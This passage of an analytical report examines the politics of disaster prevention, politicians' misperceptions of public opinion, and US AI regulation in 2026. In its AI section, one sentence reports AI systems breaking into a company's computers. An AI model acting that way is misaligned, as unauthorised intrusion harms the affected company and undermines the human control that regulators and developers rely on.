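The voter should replace an incumbent who proposes a project, because that incumbent is less likely to be honest than an unknown challenger, who has a 70% chance of being honest. An incumbent who proposes nothing has a 94% chance, so the voter should keep them. Honest politicians who want another term will therefore stop proposing projects, even necessary ones, which makes any large project look even more suspicious. Disaster relief probably raises less suspicion, because everyone can see the damage it is meant to repair.

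If Gailmard and Patty are right, people can want more protection and still vote against a politician who offers it. This fits Jacobs and Matthews's finding that Americans were more willing to pay into a fund that the government could spend only on a stated purpose. But the survey by Gilens and his colleagues is evidence against it. Respondents rated the risk of corruption between a "fair" and a "good" reason to put relief first, below several other reasons. They also favoured governors who had raised taxes to pay for prevention.

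Healy and Malhotra found that voters ignored preparedness spending, whereas the model predicts that they would punish it. This finding is weaker evidence against the model than it seems, because incumbents in the model avoid spending that voters would punish, so election results would contain few examples of punishment.

### How wide support can produce few votes

Most voters can support prevention and still not reward politicians for it at the polls. Preparedness spending can change someone's vote only if they notice it, credit the right politician, and care about it more than about the economy or their party. Healy and Malhotra measured the combined effect of these steps. The experiment with imaginary governors did not test whether voters notice the spending, because the researchers told every respondent what the governor had spent.

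If only one voter in twenty knew about the spending, the 9.9-point increase in firm support would shrink to about half a point. Even that is too large to fit the election results. Healy and Malhotra's margin of error excludes a gain of much more than a tenth of a point when preparedness spending rises from $1 to $10 per person. This is a rough comparison between what people say about governors and how they voted for presidents, but it suggests either that almost nobody knows about preparedness spending or that people reward it less than they say they would.

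Voters may plausibly fail to reward prevention because they don't know about it, since news reports on disasters concentrate on the damage. A reader commenting on *Experts and the politics of disaster prevention*, a blog post about the study by Gilens and his co-authors, remarked that nobody thanks civil engineers when a dam doesn't break.

Project Impact, an American programme of the late 1990s, was meant to make preparedness more visible. The Federal Emergency Management Agency gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million and involved local businesses and community leaders. Between 1996 and 2000, the vote share of the Democrats, who held the presidency, changed 1.9% more favourably in these communities than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra call this result only suggestive, because they could not control for all the ways these communities may have differed from others. The next administration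 cancelled the programme in February 2001, on the day of an earthquake near Seattle, where the programme was credited with limiting the damage.

Voters may also have little reason to reward politicians for preparing if they think it is not the government's job. Wehde and Nowlin surveyed residents of the American South Atlantic and Gulf coasts and found that they assigned governments limited responsibility for hurricane preparedness. Conservatives and people with low trust in government were especially likely to hold individuals responsible. *Building Resilience in Texas* (Dvir, 2025), a survey about protecting infrastructure from natural hazards, found that people's views of the government's role predicted their support for policies better than any other factor.

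Politicians may still fear blame. Gilens and his co-authors cite a study by Arceneaux and Stein of a large American city that flooded shortly before a mayoral election. Most residents thought government policies had made their neighbourhood either more or less prepared, and these views were associated with opposition to the mayor. Generous relief does not always protect a government from blame. The federal government paid more than $94.8 billion in relief after Hurricane Katrina, but the Republicans suffered heavy losses in 2006 and 2008. The war in Iraq and the economy also hurt the party in those years, so the losses are weak evidence of how voters responded to Katrina.

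The possibility of blame gives the governor a little more reason to build the barrier, since the governor could lose votes if the flood comes, as it does in 8% of terms, and the city has no barrier. Short, one of Gilens's co-authors, told Georgia Tech that officials should feel emboldened to invest in prevention. He thinks a backlash is unlikely if the spending is not wasteful, the project has support from both parties and officials explain why it is needed. Healy and Malhotra's results partly support him, since they found no significant punishment for preparedness spending. But a politician who expects neither reward nor punishment for a levee still has an electoral reason to spend the money on something that wins votes.

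### Disasters without precedent

This evidence comes mostly from disasters that Americans know well. In 95% of Healy and Malhotra's observations, the county had suffered at least one event that caused $50,000 or more in damage during the three years before the election. The $15 estimate depends on comparing damage from such events across many places and years, which nobody can do for an engineered pandemic or a nuclear war.

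An officeholder is also much less likely to benefit from preventing rarer disasters. If a catastrophe has a 0.1% chance of happening each year, the chance that it happens in a four-year term is about 0.4%. To break even, a measure that loses 1 percentage point of the vote would have to gain about 250 points when the catastrophe came, which is impossible. Politicians would have to get credit for the measure before a catastrophe or go without it.

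Relief may compete less with prevention for voters' support when the risk is a global catastrophe, because a government might be unable to send cheques afterwards. We can therefore learn little from the choice between prevention and relief in these surveys about whether people would pay for protection when relief is impossible. Gilens and his co-authors did ask about pandemics, and even in the sceptical groups most people said the government should have spent more to prepare before Covid-19. But they answered in 2021, with hindsight, and many might have answered differently in 2019.

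National defence is an encouraging comparison. Gilens and his co-authors point out that Americans strongly support spending on it, even though it prepares for uncertain threats, benefits the whole country instead of particular people, and is hard to monitor for waste. Healy and Malhotra mention airport security, which passengers can see and which received large investments after the September 11th attacks. In both cases, however, people could picture an enemy or remember an attack, which they cannot do with an engineered pathogen.

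## What officials believe about voters and about experts

A governor considering a flood barrier seldom has a poll of the city's voters, so must guess how they feel about it. This guess is a *second-order belief*, a belief about what other people believe. A governor who underestimates support may drop a popular barrier before anyone has objected. The governor may also distrust the engineers' advice, misunderstand it or never find time to read it.

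### How well American politicians know their districts

In *Bias In Perceptions of Public Opinion Among Political Elites*, Broockman and Skovron (2017) compared what politicians believed about their constituents' opinions with what constituents told pollsters. They collected 3,765 questionnaires from American politicians in 2012 and 2014. The main survey, in October 2014, went to candidates for state legislatures, including sitting legislators, and about a fifth of them answered. Each politician estimated what percentage of people in the district would agree with several statements about policy. Broockman and Skovron estimated actual opinion in the same districts from a 2014 national survey that asked 56,200 people about nearly identical statements.

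| Policy | Actual support in the average district | Politicians' average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Background checks for all gun sales | 84% | 48% |
| Ban on assault rifles | 57% | 39% |
| Same-sex marriage | 57% | 50% |
| Abortion always allowed as a matter of choice | 55% | 46% |
| Legal status for illegal immigrants with jobs and no felony convictions | 46% | 37% |
| Letting employers refuse to cover birth control on religious grounds | 44% | 47% |
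| Letting police question anyone they think is in the country illegally | 38% | 50% |

Politicians overestimated support for the conservative position on all seven policies. The errors ranged from about 4 percentage points on birth control to about 36 on background checks. Broockman and Skovron estimate that in every district more than 70% of people supported background checks, although most politicians thought their constituents were evenly divided or opposed.

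The politicians' estimates rose steadily with actual support across districts, but they were too conservative throughout. A shared error like this does more damage than random errors. When some members of a legislature guess too high and others too low, their mistakes may cancel out in a vote. But if every member guesses 20 points too low, they will all think a bill with 60% support has only 40%.

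People who are unsure of a percentage tend to move their answer towards 50, which could explain the errors on the last two policies in the table. This tendency cannot explain why politicians estimated support for an assault rifle ban at 39% when most people favoured one.

Republican politicians made larger errors than Democrats. Even in districts where most people favoured same-sex marriage, Republican politicians believed on average that opponents outnumbered supporters by three to one. Broockman and Skovron suspect that politicians hear from an unrepresentative part of the public. In a 2008 survey, Republican citizens were 39% more likely than Democrats to say they had contacted their House representative, and they were especially likely to contact politicians of their own party.

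Suppose a district has equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats, and 10% of the Democrats write to their representative. Then 13.9% of the Republicans write, and they send 58% of the letters. A representative who treated the letters as a fair sample would overestimate the Republican share of the district by 8 points. That might explain the smaller errors in the table, but it would not explain the error on background checks unless people who write about guns are far more hostile to regulation than other Republicans. They may well be, since conservative citizens are particularly well organised on gun policy.

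### Other countries and another way of asking

For *Do Politicians Outside the United States Also Think Voters Are More Conservative*, Pilet, Sheffer and colleagues (2023) interviewed 866 members of national and regional parliaments in Belgium, Canada, Germany and Switzerland in person in 2018 and 2019, and asked them similar questions. Averaged over all the statements, 81% of the politicians thought the public was more conservative than it was. The share ranged from 64% in Wallonia, the French-speaking part of Belgium, to 92% in Canada. The errors were largest on pensions. The exception was immigration, on which politicians in Canada and Germany thought the public was more liberal than it was.

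The contact explanation had less support abroad. Except on pensions, conservative citizens were not consistently more likely than liberal ones to have contacted a politician. Right-wing politicians also did not consistently make larger errors than left-wing ones. Pilet and colleagues mention other possible causes, such as business groups that give politicians right-leaning information, but did not test them.

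Another study of political elites found less evidence that the errors lean in one direction. One of its researchers told the Niskanen Center, an American think tank, that elites tend to believe the public agrees with them. Psychologists call this the false consensus effect.

Part of the error may also come from how researchers ask the question. In *Beyond the mean*, Dias, Lucas and Sheffer (2026) asked 788 municipal politicians in Canada to place their average constituent on a scale from 0 (left) to 10 (right), and also to spread 20 tokens along the scale, each standing for 5% of residents. A politician who puts eight tokens at 3, six at 5 and six at 8 implies an average of 5.1, perhaps without having that number in mind. The direct answers were on average 0.67 points too far to the right, compared with 0.19 points for the averages calculated from the tokens.

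Politicians first placed tokens for residents who shared their own views, and later added too many for conservatives. The two mistakes roughly cancelled out for left-wing politicians but added up for right-wing ones.

Politicians who had placed the tokens first also gave better direct answers afterwards, so part of the improvement seems to come from thinking harder. Dias and colleagues argue that politicians think harder about opinion in their daily work than they do in a survey. If so, surveys exaggerate the errors that affect policy. That is plausible for housing or policing, which take up much of a local politician's time, but less so for a pandemic stockpile they have hardly considered. The experiment also measured general ideology, not support for a particular law, so we cannot tell how much of the 36-point error on background checks would disappear.

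In *Do Political Leaders Understand Public Opinion Better than Backbenchers?*, Walgrave, Sevenans and colleagues (2025) found that leaders misjudged public opinion about as often as other members, and by nearly as much. The study used interviews from the same four countries, and its sample included 89 ministers, party leaders and parliamentary leaders. Politicians thought that leaders were especially good at judging public opinion, but the colleagues they named as the best judges did no better than the rest. A minister who rejects a measure because "the public would never accept it" is therefore probably no better informed about public opinion than a backbencher.

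### What citizens believe about one another

Citizens make similar mistakes. Sparkman, Geiger and Weber (2022), in *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support*, asked 6,119 Americans what share of the country supported each of four climate policies. They took the figures for actual support from surveys the same polling company had run for Yale University in the same year, using the same policy descriptions.

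| Item | Actual share | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Wind and solar power on public land | 80% | 43% |
| Tax on fossil fuel companies, returned to Americans through tax breaks | 67% | 37% |
| All electricity from renewable sources | 66% | 40% |
| Green New Deal, a package of climate and jobs policies | 66% | 38% |
| Being worried about climate change | 66% | 43% |

Between 79% and 88% of respondents guessed too low, depending on the item. Republicans gave lower estimates than Democrats, but Democrats' average estimates were also below 50% on every policy. Respondents judged opinion in their own state no more accurately than national opinion.

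The "actual" figures also depend on the answer options. When Dechezleprêtre and colleagues included a neutral option, only 34% of Americans supported a carbon tax with equal payments. The two taxes differ, but a respondent who guessed 37% may have been thinking of people who actively want such a tax rather than everyone who would say yes to a pollster. If so, the misperception is smaller than it looks.

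People may also misjudge the country because their friends think as they do. *Can homophily explain public underestimation of climate policy support?* tests this explanation by simulating social networks and comparing them with the survey by Sparkman and colleagues. *Homophily* is the tendency to associate with like-minded people. Let *f* be the share of the population that supports a policy, *a* the chance that two supporters know each other, and *b* the chance that a supporter and an opponent do. In one of the simulated networks, the share of supporters among a typical supporter's contacts is

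*f × a / (f × a + (1 − f) × b)*

Suppose two-thirds of people support the policy, and two people have a 60% chance of being in contact if they agree about it and a 30% chance if they disagree. On average, supporters then make up 80% of a supporter's contacts and half of an opponent's. If everyone guesses the level of support from their own contacts, supporters guess too high and opponents too low. The average guess is 70%, slightly above the true level. Supporters would also guess too low only if they preferred the company of opponents, which is unlikely.

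The explanation works somewhat better if people also assume that opinion is evenly split and only partly trust what they observe. With moderate distrust, the supporters in the example would guess 67% instead of 80%, and the overall average guess would drop to 61%, still far above the 37% that Americans guessed for the carbon tax.

The simulations matched the survey more closely when opponents held the best-connected positions in the network, as they might if the media gave them too much prominence. But an earlier study of American television by some of the same researchers found that some channels strongly favoured climate policy and others strongly opposed it, with no clear tilt overall. The cause therefore remains unknown. The researchers also call for repeat surveys because their comparison relies on only one.

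*Globally representative evidence on the actual and perceived support for climate action* (Andre, Boneva, Chopra and colleagues, 2024) reports a global survey that asked people whether they would give a small part of their income to fight global warming, and how many of their fellow citizens they thought would do so. People around the world generally underestimated others' willingness to contribute. Those who expected more of others were also more willing to contribute themselves. Believing that others will pay may encourage people to pay, but willing people may also assume that others are like them.

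### Whether the errors change decisions

There is good evidence that politicians act on what they believe voters want. Broockman and Skovron cite field experiments in which a few dozen calls from constituents, or a single poll of the constituency, changed how legislators voted. The experiments chose at random which legislators received this information, so its effect can be separated from that of their own convictions. Legislators who rely on such calls could misjudge what voters want, because a few dozen callers are rarely a representative sample of a district.

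It is harder to show that a mistaken belief has stopped a particular law. A legislator who thinks 48% of the district supports background checks might vote against them even after learning that 84% do. The legislator may fear a well-organised minority, agree with it, or know that few supporters of the checks will base their vote on the issue. Politicians may also hold a position for other reasons and then come to believe that the public shares it. That would help explain why Republicans made larger errors on guns and marriage, but not why Democrats erred in the same direction.

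Dias and colleagues also point to research showing that democracies mostly enact policies that match public opinion. This would be surprising if politicians regularly acted on errors as large as those in the surveys. Many politicians may correct their views when a bill comes to a vote and colleagues, parties and newspapers start commissioning polls. They would not make this correction for measures that never come to a vote, which include much of what experts recommend on catastrophic risk.

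The evidence about citizens is weaker. Sparkman and colleagues suggest that people who think they are in a minority may stop talking about climate change or conform to what they imagine others think. They surveyed people's beliefs about others' opinions but did not test whether correcting those beliefs would make anyone speak up.

None of the surveys of politicians described here asked about pandemics, nuclear war or dangerous technology. We cannot predict from the conservative lean in politicians' estimates how they would misjudge support for preparing against such dangers, because majorities in both American parties favour prevention. They might underestimate that support because hardly anyone calls to demand preparation. But if they also believe, perhaps correctly, that preparedness decides few votes, a poll showing 70% support would give them little reason to act.

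### What people in government told Nathan and Hyams

Officials also have beliefs about experts and their advice. Nathan and Hyams held their 16 interviews on AI and biotechnology policy from late 2019 through 2020. In conversations of 30 to 80 minutes, they asked about dangers over the next 50 to 100 years, how well existing arrangements dealt with them, and what stood in the way of better ones. They grouped the patterns they found in the transcripts into four themes, which they call scepticism, realism, influence, and governance outside government.

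Officials were sceptical mostly about existing arrangements, and less about whether the dangers were real. A United Nations specialist in health security said in early 2020 that "if a crisis hits tomorrow, it's too late". An author of AI policy did not know what the response to a big international crisis involving AI would be. Others soon turned from threats to practical tasks. Early in the Covid-19 crisis, a British research official, asked about future technology, spoke of the need for a small, flexible operation with a direct link to central government. Nathan and Hyams call this a "problem-solving mindset", and an official who has it will have little use for a report that stops at estimating the probability of a disaster.

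On realism, interviewees described political limits, including short-term budgets and overworked lawmakers. Nathan and Hyams distinguish two kinds of obstacle. Some advice is lost because nobody has time for it or it does not fit the usual categories, and a new routine or a better-worded proposal might solve that. Other advice conflicts with the pressures of elections, economic competition or military rivalry, and rewording it will not remove the conflict.

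The interviewees nevertheless thought that individuals could have influence, especially early on. One of them, an international civil servant, said that "you can rarely make a difference on issues where political positions have already crystallised". The same person valued small conversations with people who might later control large investments, but could never tell whether one had mattered. A European Commission official said that studies of possible futures can reveal the values hidden in a technical proposal. Senior politicians may then take a decision they would otherwise have left to technicians.

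Officials disagreed about using the language of catastrophe. One feared it would alarm senior leaders, while another hoped that within three to five years it would be possible to tell a four-star general "I work on global catastrophic and existential risk" without being taken for a "doomsday prepper". Nathan and Hyams think both may have a point. Familiar terms such as risk assessment probably work better inside government, but the language of catastrophe may help make the public aware of the danger, and some obstacles cannot be overcome without public support.

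Several interviewees placed more hope in work outside government, such as codes of conduct for scientists, technical standards, and conditions set by investors and research funders. None of them proposed, unprompted, a commissioner for future generations or a similar institution, though scholars often recommend one. They may have doubted that such bodies would work or been reluctant to reform their own institutions.

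Sixteen interviews can show that an obstacle exists but not how common it is. If four of 16 randomly chosen officials mentioned one, the true share among all officials could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 52%. This sample was not random. Nathan and Hyams recruited through trusted contacts, which gave them access to senior people but may have produced a group that thinks alike. The study contains little direct evidence about elected politicians. The interviewees' job is to influence policy, so they may overstate what one person can achieve. They spoke before general-purpose AI systems became a prominent political issue, so AI policymakers today may find it easier to get attention.

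### Experiments on how officials use research

In interviews, officials say what they think would persuade them. Researchers can test this by giving evidence to a randomly chosen group of officials and comparing their decisions with those of officials who did not receive it.

*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments with Brazilian mayors. In one, the mayors were willing to pay to learn the results of studies, valued large studies more than small ones, and revised their expectations once they knew the results. In another, the researchers told a randomly chosen group of mayors about reminder letters to taxpayers, a simple measure that had worked in earlier studies. Their municipalities were later more likely to send such letters. Some mayors seem to have failed to use a good measure only because they did not know about it.

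Officials who know about a measure often still do not adopt it. In *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2024) followed up on American cities that had run randomised trials of changes to their letters and other messages to residents. In most cases the cities did not go on to use the new version, even though the evidence came from their own population. The strength of the evidence did little to predict which changes a city adopted. Cities were much more likely to adopt a change if it altered a message they already sent than if it introduced a new one. A city that rewords its annual water bill only has to leave the new wording in place, whereas a new postcard needs someone to find the money, print it and remember to post it every year.

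In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, Vivalt and Coville (2023) showed policymakers and others findings from evaluations of development programmes and measured how much their expectations changed. Participants responded more to results that were better than they had expected than to results that were worse. They also paid too little attention to how precise the results were, which Vivalt and Coville call *variance neglect*.

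Under the standard rule for combining an earlier belief with new evidence,

*new estimate = old estimate + w × (result − old estimate)*

where *w* is the weight the result deserves. If *s* measures how uncertain the official was beforehand and *e* measures the uncertainty of the study, both as standard deviations, then

*w = s² / (s² + e²)*

Suppose an official expects a programme to raise the vaccination rate by 2 percentage points, with an uncertainty of 3, and a study finds a rise of 10. If the study has an uncertainty of 1, its weight *w* is 0.9 and the official should expect a rise of 9.2 points. If its uncertainty is 6, *w* is 0.2 and the official should expect 3.6. An official who looks only at the headline figure of 10 will revise their estimate by about the same amount in both cases.

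### From reminder letters to pandemics

Advice to send reminder letters is easy to follow. The letters cost little, and a mayor can order them without asking another government. Within months the mayor can see whether more people have paid, and can stop sending the letters if they have not. A pandemic stockpile costs far more, involves several departments, and may sit unused for decades. Advisers cannot run a randomised trial to find out whether it would work in a pandemic, so they have to rely on models, exercises and judgement. The Brazilian mayors' response is therefore weak evidence of how a finance minister would respond to Shulman and Thornley's case for a $400 billion package.

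Higher stakes could also make officials more careful. A health minister facing an outbreak will probably study the evidence more closely than a city clerk choosing between two letters, and may have the authority to override an office's habits. Such care is less likely before the outbreak, when preparedness is one task among many. The inertia that DellaVigna, Kim and Linos found may then be a greater obstacle, because several organisations have to change their routines instead of one.

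Variance neglect would be especially harmful in judgements about catastrophic risk, where much of the expected loss comes from unlikely outcomes. Suppose advisers tell a minister that two new viruses will each most likely kill 1,000 people, but that one also has a 1% chance of killing a million. A minister who remembers only the most likely figure will treat the two viruses alike, even though the 1% chance adds about 10,000 expected deaths.

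Vivalt and Coville's finding about good news is harder to apply to catastrophic risk, because their participants judged how well programmes worked, whereas experts on catastrophic risk often have to persuade officials that a danger exists. Officials might discount these warnings as they discount disappointing results, or take them more seriously because they expect to be blamed for ignoring them.

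## From majority support to law: AI regulation in the United States

In polls, most Americans say they want stricter regulation of artificial intelligence (AI). Several states have passed laws on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, but by early December 2026 Congress had passed none. In the preceding six months, two members of Congress drafted a federal bill, AI systems broke into a company's computers, and supporters and opponents of regulation spent tens of millions of dollars on a congressional election. These events left an unusually full record, which helps show where majority support fails to become law.

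### Three filters between opinion and law

*Issue priority* is how much an issue affects people's votes and attention. Suppose 80% of voters want AI regulated, but only one in fifty of them would change their vote over it. A candidate who opposes regulation then loses 1.6% of the vote, and may win back more than that with industry-funded advertisements.

*Organised interests* are the second filter. The economist Mancur Olson argued in the 1960s that small groups with much at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have little at stake. Suppose a safety rule would cost ten companies $100 million each and be worth $10 a year to each of 250 million adults. The public would gain $2.5 billion a year and the companies would lose $1 billion in total, but each company could sensibly spend $5 million to stop the rule, while hardly anyone would give up an afternoon for $10.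 The political scientist James Q. Wilson applied this reasoning to regulation. He thought that rules whose costs fall on a few and whose benefits are widely spread usually need a skilled advocate who can rouse the public, often after a scandal or a disaster.

A *veto point* is a stage at which a person or body can stop a measure. A federal bill normally has to get through a committee and a full vote in the House of Representatives, a committee in the Senate, a vote to end the Senate's debate (which takes 60 of the 100 senators), a final Senate vote, and the president's signature. If it had an 80% chance at each of these six stages, and the stages were independent, its chance of becoming law would be

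*0.8<sup>6</sup> ≈ 26%*

Veto points protect whatever law already exists, so they can also stop a bill that would weaken regulation.

### What Americans told pollsters

Fox News (2026) asked voters in May how urgent AI regulation was. The Associated Press published a poll it ran with the research centre NORC in September. The polling company Ipsos ran two polls for Reuters in the autumn. The Straits Times described one in *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, and Reuters described the other in October.

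| Poll | Dates and sample (2026) | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News | 15–18 May, 1,002 registered voters | How urgent is it for the federal government to address AI regulation? | 40% extremely, 37% very |
| Fox News | Same | Should rules put the public interest or innovation first? | 80% public interest, 19% innovation |
| Reuters/Ipsos | Four days to 20 September, 1,277 adults | Would slowing AI development be good or bad? | 55% good, 13% bad |
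| Reuters/Ipsos | Same | Is it more important to develop AI safely or to stay ahead of other countries? | 73% safely, 23% ahead |
| AP-NORC | September, adults | How fast is AI developing? | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
| Reuters/Ipsos | Six days to 5 October, 4,506 adults, including 3,526 registered voters | Could AI get out of control and risk the future of humankind? | 62% of voters agreed |

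News organisations published all of these polls. Groups that campaign on AI commission polls too, but they choose the wording and can withhold results that don't help them, so their figures are weaker evidence.

In the October poll, majorities of both parties supported stricter government regulation of AI (80% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans). However, most of the questions concern a goal rather than a specific measure, and Dechezleprêtre and colleagues found in their climate surveys that people who share a goal can disagree widely about the means. Fox News found that 51% of voters wanted the federal government to have a great deal of responsibility for AI, but 54% said the same of the technology industry. A voter who wants companies to regulate themselves and one who wants a federal licensing agency could both have called the matter urgent.

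Survey questions that force a choice also make opinion look more settled than it may be. Respondents who had to pick between safety and staying ahead mostly picked safety. When AP-NORC asked about each aim separately, about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, but about half said the same about promoting innovation.

Voters who care about AI have no obvious party to reward. About four in ten people told AP-NORC that they trusted neither party on the issue, and only about half of Democrats and half of Republicans thought their own party would handle it better.

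### What voters had in mind on election day

*Voters fiercely reject data centers*, by Nazzaro and Frazin, reports on an NBC News exit poll from the congressional elections of 3 November 2026. In the poll, 23% of voters said that data centres, which house the computers that run AI, were "crucial" to their vote for Congress, and another 33% called them a "major" factor. A briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), gives the same total of 56% but describes the question as being about "AI and data centers".

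That difference in wording matters because someone who dislikes the noise from a nearby data centre may have no opinion on frontier AI. The best evidence on people's reasons comes from an August survey of 1,000 adults, reported in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*. In the survey, 65% opposed data centres in their communities. Asked to explain in their own words, 28% of all respondents mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% the cost of electricity and other utilities, while 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI and the industry.

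Jobs probably mattered too. In the October Reuters/Ipsos poll, 84% of voters saw AI as a threat to American workers, compared with 60% who said this about illegal immigration. More people therefore worried about jobs than about losing control of AI, though 62% worried about that too. Nobody seems to have asked voters on the day which of these worries affected their choice, so it would be a mistake to treat the 56% as votes against extinction or to rule out that the danger played a part.

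AI also ranked below other issues. Bolt (2026), in *President Trump's 2024 Coalition Just Crumbled. The Exit Poll Numbers Are Stunning*, listed five issues from the exit polls, and AI and data centres came last. According to Nazzaro and Frazin, voters were more concerned about the economy, petrol prices, corruption and the state of democracy. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) cites a separate exit poll in which data centres were a major factor for over half of voters but not the most crucial issue. Since people could call every issue a major factor, the 56% does not show how many would have voted differently if AI had never come up.

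Voters approved 40 of 41 ballot measures to limit data centres, including a 180-day moratorium in Maine and a ban in Ohio. Ballot measures remove the problem of priority, because voters can reject a data centre without giving up a preferred party or candidate. They also bypass most of the veto points.

Politicians in Texas and Washington noticed. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, had said the state would be the "epicenter of AI development", but in 2026 he announced that it would stop issuing permits for data centres. He lost to a Democrat who said the pause existed in name only. According to Crowell & Moring, the Senate voted 73 to 25 on 9 November to advance a bill that would, among other things, protect electricity customers from the costs of data centres. The bill would also change the rules for federal permits, a change that has its own supporters, but no frontier AI bill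 has come close to such a vote.

### Leading the Future and Public First

Two networks of political groups led the spending on AI in the midterms. They work mainly through super PACs, which may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates. The figures below come from a Bloomberg report on the results that NDTV Profit carried.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
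| Aim | Light federal regulation | Stricter regulation |
| Backers | Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, Greg Brockman, president of OpenAI, and others | Dario Amodei, co-founder of Anthropic, and other advocates of AI safety |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates for Congress | 48 | 17 |
| Winners | 41, with two races undecided | 10 |

Candidates backed by Leading the Future won 85% of the time and those backed by Public First won 59%, but Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. A group that supported 40 candidates who each had a 95% chance of winning could expect 38 winners even if its support changed no votes. The group might still benefit, since a member of Congress may take a call from a donor whose help was unnecessary.

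Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, analysed federal records up to late October and found that AI groups had put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general election races. They had spent far more in the primaries, where each party chooses its candidates. Campaign finance observers told Sledge that the groups had realised how unpopular AI was. If so, voters' opinions limited the influence the groups could buy.

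Candidates did not always agree with the networks that supported them. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship of Florida, but Donalds publicly supported state AI rules that the group's funders opposed.

Supporters of AI regulation spent slightly more than opponents, though Olson's argument would lead one to expect money on only one side. The supporters' money came largely from people at or close to one AI company and from a few other wealthy donors, not from the millions of people who tell pollsters that AI is moving too fast. These donors are also a small group with much at stake. According to Sledge, Anthropic itself gave millions to a non-profit associated with Public First, on the condition that the money not go to elections. The public's side may therefore depend on a company whose interests could change.

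### The Bores primary

The most expensive fight was over Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly who had sponsored the state's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act. He ran in the 23 June Democratic primary for a safe seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against him. Groups that favour AI safety spent more than $19 million for him, most of it from the Public First network, according to Transformer's *What Alex Bores' defeat tells us about AI politics*. Bores lost to Micah Lasher by 35% to 39%, with 87% of the votes counted.

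The evidence that this was a victory for the industry is thin, though many people saw it as one. Lasher had worked for the retiring representative, who endorsed him, as did the governor. Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, put at least $10 million into supporting him. Bettors on the prediction market Kalshi gave Bores a 10% chance when Leading the Future entered the race in November 2025, and 31% on the eve of the vote. Transformer notes that the attacks brought Bores national publicity and sympathetic coverage, and provoked much of the spending in his favour. The money on both sides may have roughly cancelled out, or neither side's may have mattered much.

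An attack can still frighten other politicians, whatever its effect on the target. *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026) reports Bores's warning that the spending would deter other legislators from regulating AI. This effect is hard to measure because there is no record of the bills that legislators were too nervous to write. By November, though, the threat looked weaker. Brockman backed out of a planned second donation of $25 million to Leading the Future after OpenAI employees protested. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden who now works for a progressive advocacy group, told Bloomberg that members of Congress would fear voters on this issue more than the industry's money.

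### A national swing to the Democrats

Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Public First called the results "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation. But a swing this large would have elected many of the same people even if nobody had mentioned AI.

If a Democratic challenger would have lost by 3 percentage points in an ordinary year, and the national mood improves every Democrat's margin by 6 points, the challenger wins by 3 points with or without advertisements about AI. Manny Rutinel, the author of a broad AI law in Colorado, may have been such a candidate when he unseated a Republican with help from Public First. The national mood may also explain the industry's losses. Leading the Future spent about $4.1 million on Darline Graham, the Republican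 candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, who lost in a year when Republicans were losing in many unlikely places.

White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, reported that the side backed by AI and cryptocurrency groups had lost nine of the twelve competitive races decided by the morning after the election. Most of the losers were Republicans, and the biggest loss by far was cryptocurrency money spent in Ohio. Isolating the effect of AI would require comparing candidates in similar seats who differed only in their position on AI or in the amount AI groups spent on them.

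Exit polls suggest other causes for the swing. CBS News (2026) describes the election as a referendum on President Donald Trump, driven partly by frustration with the economy. Most voters also thought that his tariffs had hurt the economy and that attacking Iran was the wrong decision.

The August survey suggests that AI contributed. People who opposed data centres were more likely to plan to vote for Democrats, even after accounting for their party, ideology and background. This is some evidence, but voters who had turned against Trump for other reasons may have come to oppose data centres because he praised them.

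### Who can stop a bill in Congress

The veto points first blocked legislation that the industry wanted. In 2025 Republicans added a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws to a large budget bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). A second attempt, attached to the annual defence bill, also failed. In December Trump signed an executive order telling the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband funding from states whose AI laws the department considered onerous. States threatened to sue.

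In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the next proposal, a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build AI models, a restriction known as *preemption*. In exchange, the largest developers would have had to publish safety plans, report serious incidents and submit to an independent audit every six months, with fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), the draft defined a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage. A disaster of that size is millions of times smaller than the global catastrophes in Shulman and Thornley's calculation, so the rules would have covered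 far more than extinction risks.

As a single bill, the draft would have gone to as many as eight House committees. Its sponsors split it up, and in July the House Science Committee approved eleven bills that contained most of the package (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). None had reached the full House by mid-September, and Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow."

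The safety rules became the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte introduced on 23 July. It went to a different committee, Energy and Commerce. The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development or use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. It would also prevent states from imposing their own requirements on developers to disclose risks, undergo audits and report incidents. After the election, Trahan began to rewrite the bill so that stricter state laws would survive, but Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the start of December. The election had given the Democrats reason to expect better terms, so they had less reason to accept the original bargain.

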